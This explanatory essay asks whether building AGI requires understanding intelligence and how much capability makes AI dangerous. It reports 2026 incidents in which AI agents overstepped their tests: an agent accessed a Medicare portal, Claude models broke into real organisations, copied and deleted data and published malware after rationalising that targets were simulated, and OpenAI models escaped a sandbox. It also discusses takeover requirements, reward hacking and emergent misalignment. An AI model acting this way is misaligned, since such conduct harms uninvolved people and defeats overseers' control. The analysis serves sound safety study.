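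Training also resembles Popper's method of guesses and criticism more than Deutsch allows. For example, a model can make many attempts at a proof while a computer rejects the failures. But the model does not choose the problem, and Deutsch has recently put more weight on that choice. He met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman proposed a test in which a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and explains why it picked the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own*. A GPT-8 that passed would count however its developers had made it, even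 if they did not know Popper's work.

### Narrow success and common sense

In *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Siskin lists points from a talk by Deutsch, including "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) reaches a similar view from the history of the field in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She describes the "first-step fallacy", a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used for the belief that every improvement in a program is a step towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. People have called Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 first steps towards general intelligence.

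The record of such forecasts is poor. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In the 1980s companies built expert systems, which applied rules written by human specialists. They failed in unfamiliar situations, because the specialists relied on common sense that they had never thought to write down. Mitchell sees a related fault in neural networks, which can learn shortcuts, patterns that give the right answers on the training examples for the wrong reasons. Common sense, in her account, includes what infants know about space, time, causes and other people, along with the ability to form general concepts and draw analogies. In 2021 she wrote that no one knew how to capture it in a machine.

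In a 2019 newspaper essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell also argued that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system. Its emotions, biases and sense of self may be part of what makes it general, so she argued that we shouldn't expect a machine to have human breadth and none of the human limitations. She admits that she cannot prove this. Her best illustration comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". People's neurons do elaborate calculations, but people can't use those calculations to add up a grocery bill.

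Language models have partly confirmed Hofstadter's guess. Early ones often got long multiplications wrong, even though their chips did trillions of multiplications a second. Developers then gave the models calculators, and current models can write and run short programs. With these tools, a model can use the computer's speed at arithmetic much as a person does, only faster.

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of assuming that success at one task is progress towards general intelligence. Whether it is progress depends on whether the ability carries over to other tasks. Deep Blue's values for rooks were useless outside chess, whereas a single language model can translate, write programs and discuss a medical problem. Mitchell's 2021 list of the hardest challenges for machines included carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement. Chatbots were conversing with the general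 public within two years, but their success is no evidence either way about whether machines will soon manage the walking.

Mitchell wants a science of intelligence so that people can tell what counts as progress, but she doesn't claim that builders must wait for a theory. She quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who in 1977 likened AI to alchemy but added that the alchemists' experience supplied the data for chemistry. Her argument is strongest against confident predictions of when general AI will arrive. It also counts against her own 2019 estimate that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries", since nobody can estimate how far away it is without a way to measure progress. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), a survey of such arguments, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy object that a gap in people's understanding is no reason to feel reassured.

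### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, and hold that AGI is impossible, with or without a theory. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument and answers their critics. They argue that a computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, meaning one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what these systems do.

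The formal core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average across many separate histories. Landgrebe and Smith show how this can fail with a gamble taken from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of these factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a fall of about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with 100 euros, then after twenty rounds the expected average is about 265 euros, while a player with ten wins and ten losses has 35. About three players in four have lost money, so the crowd's average is a poor guide to how a single player will do.

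Machine learning depends on a similar step from training examples to future cases. Statistical theory supports this step if the future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations unlike earlier ones. If so, a low error in training does not guarantee a low error in future cases.

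Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but a method may work without one. They count all of inanimate nature as complex, including the atmosphere, yet meteorologists use partial models to make useful forecasts several days ahead. The question is therefore how partial a model can be and still produce intelligent behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith also say that a human brain can respond well to such situations without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Brains do this without predicting everything around them, and it's hard to see why a machine would need to.

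Landgrebe and Smith spend much of the 2026 paper on arguments that AGI must be possible, and here they do better. One argument uses a theorem that a large enough network can match any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as anyone likes. They reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right weights. Another is Deutsch's own argument that a computer could simulate a brain. They reply that someone would first have to know the state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. This is a serious obstacle to copying a brain atom by atom, but no developer of language models is trying to do that. Both replies show that the optimists lack a proof, but they don't prove that AGI is impossible.

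Landgrebe and Smith also distrust test scores. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leaked answers make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct programs make it look worse. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests are not evidence for their thesis.

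### A theorem about learning from people

The most ambitious argument is meant to be a mathematical proof. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which an engineer, Dr Ingenia, tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Ingenia has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. Each example pairs a situation, s, with a behaviour, b, that a person might show in it. A string of n binary digits describes the situation, so n measures how complicated situations can be.

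Ingenia's task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is as follows. Given a limit K on program length and a way to draw examples from a distribution D, find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those a person might show in situation s. If there are eight possible behaviours and two of them fit the situation, a random guess succeeds a quarter of the time, and A only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The learning method may also fail often, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

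The proof links this task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies examples (x, y), in which x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two cases holds. In the "perfect" case, some efficient program of length k or less always predicts y from x. In the "chance" case, no program of that length beats a coin toss by more than a minute amount. The solver has to say which case it is. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve the puzzle in these steps:

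1. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method on examples from the puzzle, which produces a program.
3. Test the program on fresh examples and record its score.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it doesn't.

In the perfect case a suitable program exists, so with enough runs the method will almost certainly find one that beats a coin toss. In the chance case no such program exists. The steps therefore give the right answer with high probability, and they are fast if the learning method is fast. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

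Van Rooij and colleagues then use a result from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that implies the puzzle is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would too.

That is a contradiction only if no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices and occasional errors, can solve every NP problem. The assumption has to cover randomized algorithms because Hirahara's proof and the five steps both use random choices. It is a little stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which covers only algorithms without randomness, and nobody has proved either.

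In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, takes exponential time. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), presents an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any true exponential. Such a running time can still be far from polynomial, as it would be for a hypothetical algorithm that takes 2^√n steps.

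| n | n² steps | 2^√n steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 10³⁰ |
| 400 | 160,000 | about 1 million | about 10¹²⁰ |
| 10,000 | 100 million | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |

P versus NP is still open, so the refutation leaves the theorem's assumption intact. But it does affect the conclusion van Rooij and colleagues draw from the theorem, that learning human-level behaviour would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. If the assumption is true, NP-hardness rules out polynomial time, but it does not determine how much longer the task takes. Theorists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to estimate this, and they no longer can.

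The theorem also has a more basic problem, separate from 3-SAT. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D changes meaning. It stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, because the learning method has to handle whatever the puzzle supplies. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything learnable. Computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s, and it doesn't settle whether a fast method can learn from people.

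Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human-like AI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that this task is intractable too, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also show that it is intractable to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is a trivial task. Human behaviour is highly structured, for example by the rules that limit a chess player's moves, and a learning method can suit that structure. Image-recognition networks suit the structure of photographs, though they would do badly on arbitrary data.

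Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic scrambling functions, which are thought to be impossible to learn from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy answers that people do such work with pen and paper, and the data could include their intermediate steps. He doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is learnable, but his point defeats van Rooij and colleagues' claim that their result is a lower limit on the real difficulty. They base that claim on the good conditions they gave Ingenia, but they also made the task harder by requiring success on every distribution.

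The limit on program length also matters, because in the chance case only programs of length k or less are certain to fail. A learning method that could produce longer programs might beat a coin toss there, and step 5 would then give the wrong answer. Theorists have had great trouble showing that learning is NP-hard without such limits, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes the connection as still "elusive" after decades of work. The definition of success is also odd for a debate about powerful machines. A brilliant chess move that no human would play lies outside Bₛ and so counts as an error.

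### A limit of language models or of all training?

LeCun, who defended building before theory in 2017, is now among the best-known critics of language models. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, covers what he thinks the models lack. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he thinks this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and not just larger models.

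A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite. One of LeCun's objections is that no one knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable anyway. Scientists deal with unpredictable detail by leaving it out. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, amount and temperature without using the position of each molecule. LeCun wants machines to learn such simplified descriptions and make their predictions in those terms.

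LeCun also thinks a machine needs a world model, which predicts the state of the world after a given action. The machine could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. A pure language model produces one word after another without any such search. Some newer systems generate many answers and select the best, which he regards as a very primitive kind of search. Finally, developers train models on experts' answers, but these can't cover every question people might ask, so a model that seemed brilliant can fail on an unusual version of a simple question.

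LeCun's alternative is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns an observation into a simplified description, and another predicts the missing or future part of that description. The main difficulty is that the first network can give every observation the same description, which makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Researchers have to design the training to prevent this.

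JEPA is still a neural network that learns from data. Its designers choose how it learns, and they don't need to know how a mind works. LeCun lists how the brain works among the great open questions of science that he hopes AI will help to answer, which would mean building the AI first. If he is right about the limits of language models, developers will need different networks and perhaps more time, but they could still build AGI without understanding intelligence. He is the executive chairman of a company that works on advanced machine intelligence, so he has a commercial interest in emphasizing those limits, just as companies that sell language models have an interest in playing them down.

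### What trained systems did in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Sixteen months later, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he told Zvi Mowshowitz's readers in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. The maintainers of Lean and its library certified it within a day.

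There were other successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong by djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved in about six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples, which a fast but shallow search might find, made up only a fifth of the AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

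The proof counts most strongly against a prediction that Landgrebe and Smith made on 9 October 2026, six weeks earlier. They expected that machines would be unable to cope with sequences of words or symbols missing from their training material. Taken literally, this was already false, because almost any long sentence that a user types is new. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty, and training text contains only trillions of pieces. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have been in the training data either, since nobody had written one. Landgrebe and Smith can still argue that mathematics has fixed rules, while a conversation or a war does not. That would preserve their thesis for open-ended situations, but it would concede that machines can do a large part of what people ordinarily call intelligence.

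Van Rooij and colleagues extended their conclusion to single abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving, and predicted that AI would remain "off by light-years" however much it improved. This prediction has proved wrong about solving hard problems. Their remaining claim, that the machines are not like people, may well be true, but a machine can prove theorems without being like a person.

Deutsch's position is harder to judge. His essay opens with things that he says only brains can do, including understanding why there are infinitely many primes. A machine has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a far deeper result about primes, so it's no longer plausible that trained models only remix what people have already worked out. But the machine didn't have to discover that the hypothesis was worth proving, because mathematicians had been saying so for more than a century. The proof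 therefore doesn't meet the test that Deutsch accepted in 2025, which required the machine to explain why it chose the problem.

This evidence barely weakens Mitchell's argument about common sense, since she had listed complex mathematics among the things that are relatively easy for machines. LeCun's account even gives a reason to expect success in mathematics, since a computer can check a proof without waiting for human judges. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The present method could still stall on the open-ended tasks, for which nobody has anything like a proof checker. But breaking into a computer is a verifiable task, because an intruder finds out at once whether an attempt has worked.

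## How much intelligence does a machine need to threaten people?

Things with no intelligence have killed huge numbers of people. The smallpox virus, which has no brain and no aims, killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Software can also do great damage without being intelligent. In 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that copied itself between computers, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about ten billion dollars.

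Something without intelligence can do harm on this scale only if something else has made it capable of it. Evolution adapted smallpox to the human body over many generations. Skilled programmers wrote NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to the Russian military. Neither the virus nor the program could plan a response when people fought back, and vaccination wiped out smallpox in the 1970s. Intelligence makes a machine more dangerous because the machine can do work that would otherwise require a skilled person, and can look for another route when people block the first.

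A machine needs less ability if people have already given it power. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. It had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the alarm was false. The system could do little except pick out bright points in satellite pictures, but if it had controlled the Soviet missiles directly, its mistake could have started a nuclear war.

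### Programs that lend ability to a person

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment with a model that proposes new molecules as possible drugs. The model normally avoids toxic molecules, but to prepare for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers had it search for them. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of them, so nobody knows how many of the new ones would be as poisonous as the model predicted.

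This program had almost none of what people usually call intelligence. It could not hold a conversation or make a plan. A person had to supply the aim, and would also have needed the skill and equipment to make and use a weapon. Those steps are hard. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than nerve gas can kill. A narrow program can therefore contribute to a mass-casualty threat, but only by removing one of several obstacles.

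More recent reviews have looked mainly at similar tools for biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that rated 23 per cent of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and a survey that found safeguards in only 3 per cent of 375 tools. These figures do not show how many people could misuse the tools, since most of the tools are hard to use without specialist training. Large language models may make up for some of that missing training, because their broad knowledge lets them explain the tools to non-specialists.

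### Agents that do damage themselves

An AI agent can cause harm even if nobody wants it to. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber security agency, describes a small case in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not undo the removal.

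METR, which tests AI systems independently of their developers, has collected 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 24 of these from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. But 21 of the 24 come from reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models, so the list depends heavily on which companies publish their failures and can't show how common such behaviour is.

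A more serious case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI was internally testing its models' ability to find answers about Australia, according to a company statement reported in Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on emails and text messages that the government later released. OpenAI had asked an agent without the usual safeguards of public models to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then retrieved public data and non-public material from a website that publishes Medicare statistics.

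The direct harm was small. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of some internal files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". The prime minister's department later examined the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* focuses less on the immediate damage than on how poorly prepared the country was. It also criticises OpenAI for reporting the incident late. OpenAI's security team had a record of it by 12 August but did not notify anyone in Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the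 event.

People disagreed about the cause. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the site's code sent visitors to an entrance that required no login, so the agent may not have had to break in. Later documents weaken this explanation. OpenAI called the problem a security vulnerability in an email, and Services Australia, which runs the site, confirmed it. A badly protected website and a misaligned agent probably both played a part. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", although the agent was still looking for the answer OpenAI had asked for.

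### Four attacks during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's models did more damage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In September it added a fourth case and changed its explanation of the others.

In each case, Anthropic gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake had left the internet open, and the instructions didn't limit where the model could search.

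| Model | What it did | Harm | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | No worse than in the other cases, on a first assessment | Anthropic had not yet studied this closely |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target | It copied user data in bulk and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it |
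| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository | Fifteen real systems ran the software, and the model entered a security company's database | It kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access to the company's system | It decided that it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised that it wasn't |

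These attacks did not take extraordinary ability. Anthropic's July account describes basic methods and simple weaknesses in the victims' security. The models were persistent, though, and each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. OpenAI's models had shown more skill. Earlier that month, the company disclosed that they had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

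In July Anthropic blamed its set-up more than its models. It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise, which it thought was arguably reasonable. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now described two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

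The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed individual results from the incident to other copies of the model, without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. The researchers also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

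The harm required both careless set-up and misalignment. The attacks could not have reached anyone if the test environment had been sealed, and Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three main attacks. But even with internet access, a model that stopped at the first good evidence of a real victim would have done much less damage. Anthropic is assessing its own products, and it has given METR wide access to conduct an independent investigation.

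More capable models will not necessarily behave worse. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models might behave differently on the real internet, since they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

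### What a takeover would require

In all four of Anthropic's cases, a single copy of a model was trying to finish the exercise it was given. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to evade oversight. To take and keep control of the world, a machine would need to plan over months or years, predict how governments and companies would respond, and keep running while people tried to shut it down. It would probably also have to coordinate many copies of itself and hide what they were doing.

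A machine would need physical resources too. In 2019 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that without human cooperation even a power-hungry AI would remain an "impotent brain in a vat". Somebody has to build its processors and supply its electricity. This is an obstacle, but people can cooperate without knowing it. The owners of the fifteen systems that ran Mythos 5's software had not agreed to help with an attack. A machine could also pay people, or persuade them that they were working for somebody else. Mythos 5, however, tried several ways to get money for a phone number during its attack, and all of them failed.

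Causing human extinction might take more or less ability than taking over, depending on whether the machine was trying to survive. A machine that was trying to survive could not kill everyone until robots could run power stations and chip factories. One that was not trying to survive would not have to wait, but killing everyone would still be very difficult. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in a few years, and the survivors rebuilt. A single catastrophe would likely miss some isolated places, so a machine would probably have to keep pursuing the survivors or prepare several catastrophes at once.

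A machine may not have to be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense to do these things. His definition covers practically every field, while a takeover would depend mostly on strategy, persuasion, engineering and computer security. People of ordinary intelligence have seized control of whole countries when they had an army or a political party behind them. A machine might need no more ability than they had if it had similar support, but far more if it had none. Nobody can reliably measure where the threshold lies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that the systems of early 2026 were below it.

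### The artificial stupidity objection

A well-known illustration of the danger is a superintelligence that turns the whole Earth, including the people, into paperclips because making them is its only goal. To some critics, this machine sounds stupid. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet so "imbecilic" that it wreaks havoc through simple misunderstandings. In his view, intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and work out what a speaker means. The stories also require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

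Pinker is right that a superintelligence would understand its instructions. Current language models already handle vague requests fairly well. But the paperclip machine could know exactly what its makers wanted and have no goal that gave it a reason to care. A swindler can understand what the victim wants without caring about it. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led their ancestors to have children, and many use contraception anyway.

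Pinker accepts the main premise of this reply, that goals are separate from intelligence. He argues that an intelligent machine would not automatically want to dominate people, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". But if the two are separate, intelligence doesn't guarantee harmless goals either.

Bostrom calls this separation the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, in which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak version, in which almost any pairing is possible in some environment.

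The strong version is hard to defend. If everyone could read a machine's goals and refused to trade with any machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, a clever paperclip machine might get more paperclips made by giving itself a different goal. But the weak version is enough to answer Pinker, because he claims that it makes no sense at all for a brilliant machine to have a ruinous goal.

Bostrom relies on a second idea, instrumental convergence, to explain why a machine with an odd goal would be dangerous, since the orthogonality thesis doesn't explain this. Machines with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, improving themselves and protecting their final goals from change. The paperclip machine would resist being switched off because it could make no more paperclips afterwards. A machine could resist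 people without the human urge to dominate, which Pinker traces to natural selection and sees no reason for a machine to share.

The orthogonality thesis is also only a claim about what is possible. It would be true even if just one in a million ways of training a superintelligence gave it a ruinous goal. A forecast of extinction needs evidence about the goals that training actually produces, such as experiments in which a little extra training makes a capable model behave in unexpected and harmful ways.

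*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the paperclip story is highly unrealistic for a related reason. Evolution shaped perception, learning and reasoning to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. On this view, such intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and nobody can replace its values with others. This may well be true of animals, but it gives little reassurance about machines, because the values that come with an intelligence need not favour anyone else. A wolf's values, for example, do not protect sheep. Developers also train language models on tasks unrelated to survival, so any values those models acquire will have a different origin.

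The incidents of 2026 also count against Pinker's assumption that testing will come before danger. Anthropic tested its models, but the tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and the harm happened during the tests themselves. A wrong setting that nobody noticed was enough to cause it, without anyone being an idiot. But as Pinker would expect, the damage stayed small because nobody had put these models in charge of anything important.

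### One kind of intelligence or two?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) make a subtler objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the standard argument for extinction risk to two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that AI may reach a superintelligent level at which people lose control of it. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Together, these premises seem to imply that people could lose control of a machine whose goals are fatal to them.

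Müller and Cannon think the two premises, the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis, use "intelligence" in different senses. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find good means to any goal. General intelligence also includes the ability to step back and ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. They argue that the singularity claim requires general intelligence, because a machine that escapes human control has to look beyond the problem people set it, while a chess program can become unbeatable without considering anything outside the game. But the orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, since a machine that could question its goals might abandon a foolish one.

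If the two premises use different notions of intelligence, the argument is invalid. If they use the same notion, Müller and Cannon hold that at least one premise is false.

| If "intelligence" means | Could the machine escape human control? | Could it keep any goal at all? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | No, because it stays within its task | Yes |
| General intelligence | Yes | No, because it could reconsider the goal |

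They add that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could still cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. Their argument therefore does not rule out the lower levels of threat, and they could accept everything that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he proposes treating all intelligence as instrumental. Müller and Cannon offer ethical reasoning as a counterexample. They complain that people who warn about AI imagine a machine that can think about how to get more power but never about whether it should. Häggström answers that the machine can have ethical thoughts. The paperclip machine could consider whether people matter more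 than paperclips, and it would even need to understand such ideas to predict what people will do. But it would conclude that acting on them would mean fewer paperclips.

Häggström's reply refutes the claim that the argument is invalid. Instrumental intelligence doesn't have to be narrow, because the best means to a goal may lie far outside the task people had in mind. For example, Mythos 5 searched for an email address and a phone number to finish an exercise about a fictional company. If instrumental intelligence can be this broad, both premises can be true under the same notion of intelligence.

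To restore the dilemma, Müller and Cannon would have to show that a machine that reflects on a bad goal must give it up. This would follow if nobody could recognise a moral truth without being moved to act on it, a view some philosophers hold and others reject. Everyday experience gives this view little support, since many people sincerely believe they ought to give more to charity but don't do so.

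Their objection still counts against the idea that a superintelligence would keep one fixed goal forever. People change their aims after thinking about them, and language models learn from what people have written. A trained model may also have many loosely connected tendencies rather than a single final goal. Reflection could then change what it pursues. That would make its goals harder to predict but not necessarily better, since a machine might also reflect on a concern for human life and decide to drop it.

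Neither side's account fully fits the 2026 incidents. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It had the ethical thought, as Häggström would expect, but persuaded itself that the thought didn't apply, rather than weighing it against the task and rejecting it. It did this partly by treating the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as a sign that someone had staged the environment. In other cases, such thoughts did affect the models' behaviour. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The internal research model stopped of its own accord when it identified its target as real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the incident.

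## Does not understanding a machine make it more dangerous?

People have built capable machines without understanding them, but that doesn't mean they can build safe ones the same way, because trial and error corrects only the faults that people notice. Developers notice when a model can't write working programs, because it fails their tests, and they keep training it until it can. But a model with a harmful tendency may write excellent programs for months before anything brings the tendency out, so a company can sell it without realizing it is unsafe.

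Understanding a machine does not by itself make it safe either. Physicists understood the uranium bomb well enough to skip a full test before it was used. Understanding helps with safety mainly because it lets people predict how a machine will behave in untested situations. The danger of not understanding a machine therefore depends on how well developers can predict that behavior from training and tests alone.

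### What a training score leaves open

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that developers cannot choose an AI's aims by training it. The score that guides training depends only on what the network produces. Suppose one set of weights makes a model try to help its users, and another makes it try to win their approval. If both give the same answers in training, they get the same score. The difference appears later, for example when a flattering lie would please a user. In the same way, several pairs of weights gave the same price for two kilos of apples but different prices for ten.

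Researchers have seen this happen in simple systems. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran skilfully to the end and ignored the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills but pursues a goal its makers didn't intend. In a related problem, reward hacking, a model uses a loophole to earn a high score without doing the task properly.

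The argument shows that we can't tell a model's aims from a good score alone, not that those aims will be bad. Gradient descent reaches some solutions much more easily than others, and a model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing may readily pick up the ordinary idea of being helpful. Only experiments can show which tendencies training produces.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

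The best-known experiment began with a result the researchers did not expect. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller set of examples. They used 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

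The model learned to write insecure code and did so for more than 80 per cent of new requests. But its answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming also changed, and sometimes included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology or dangerous advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

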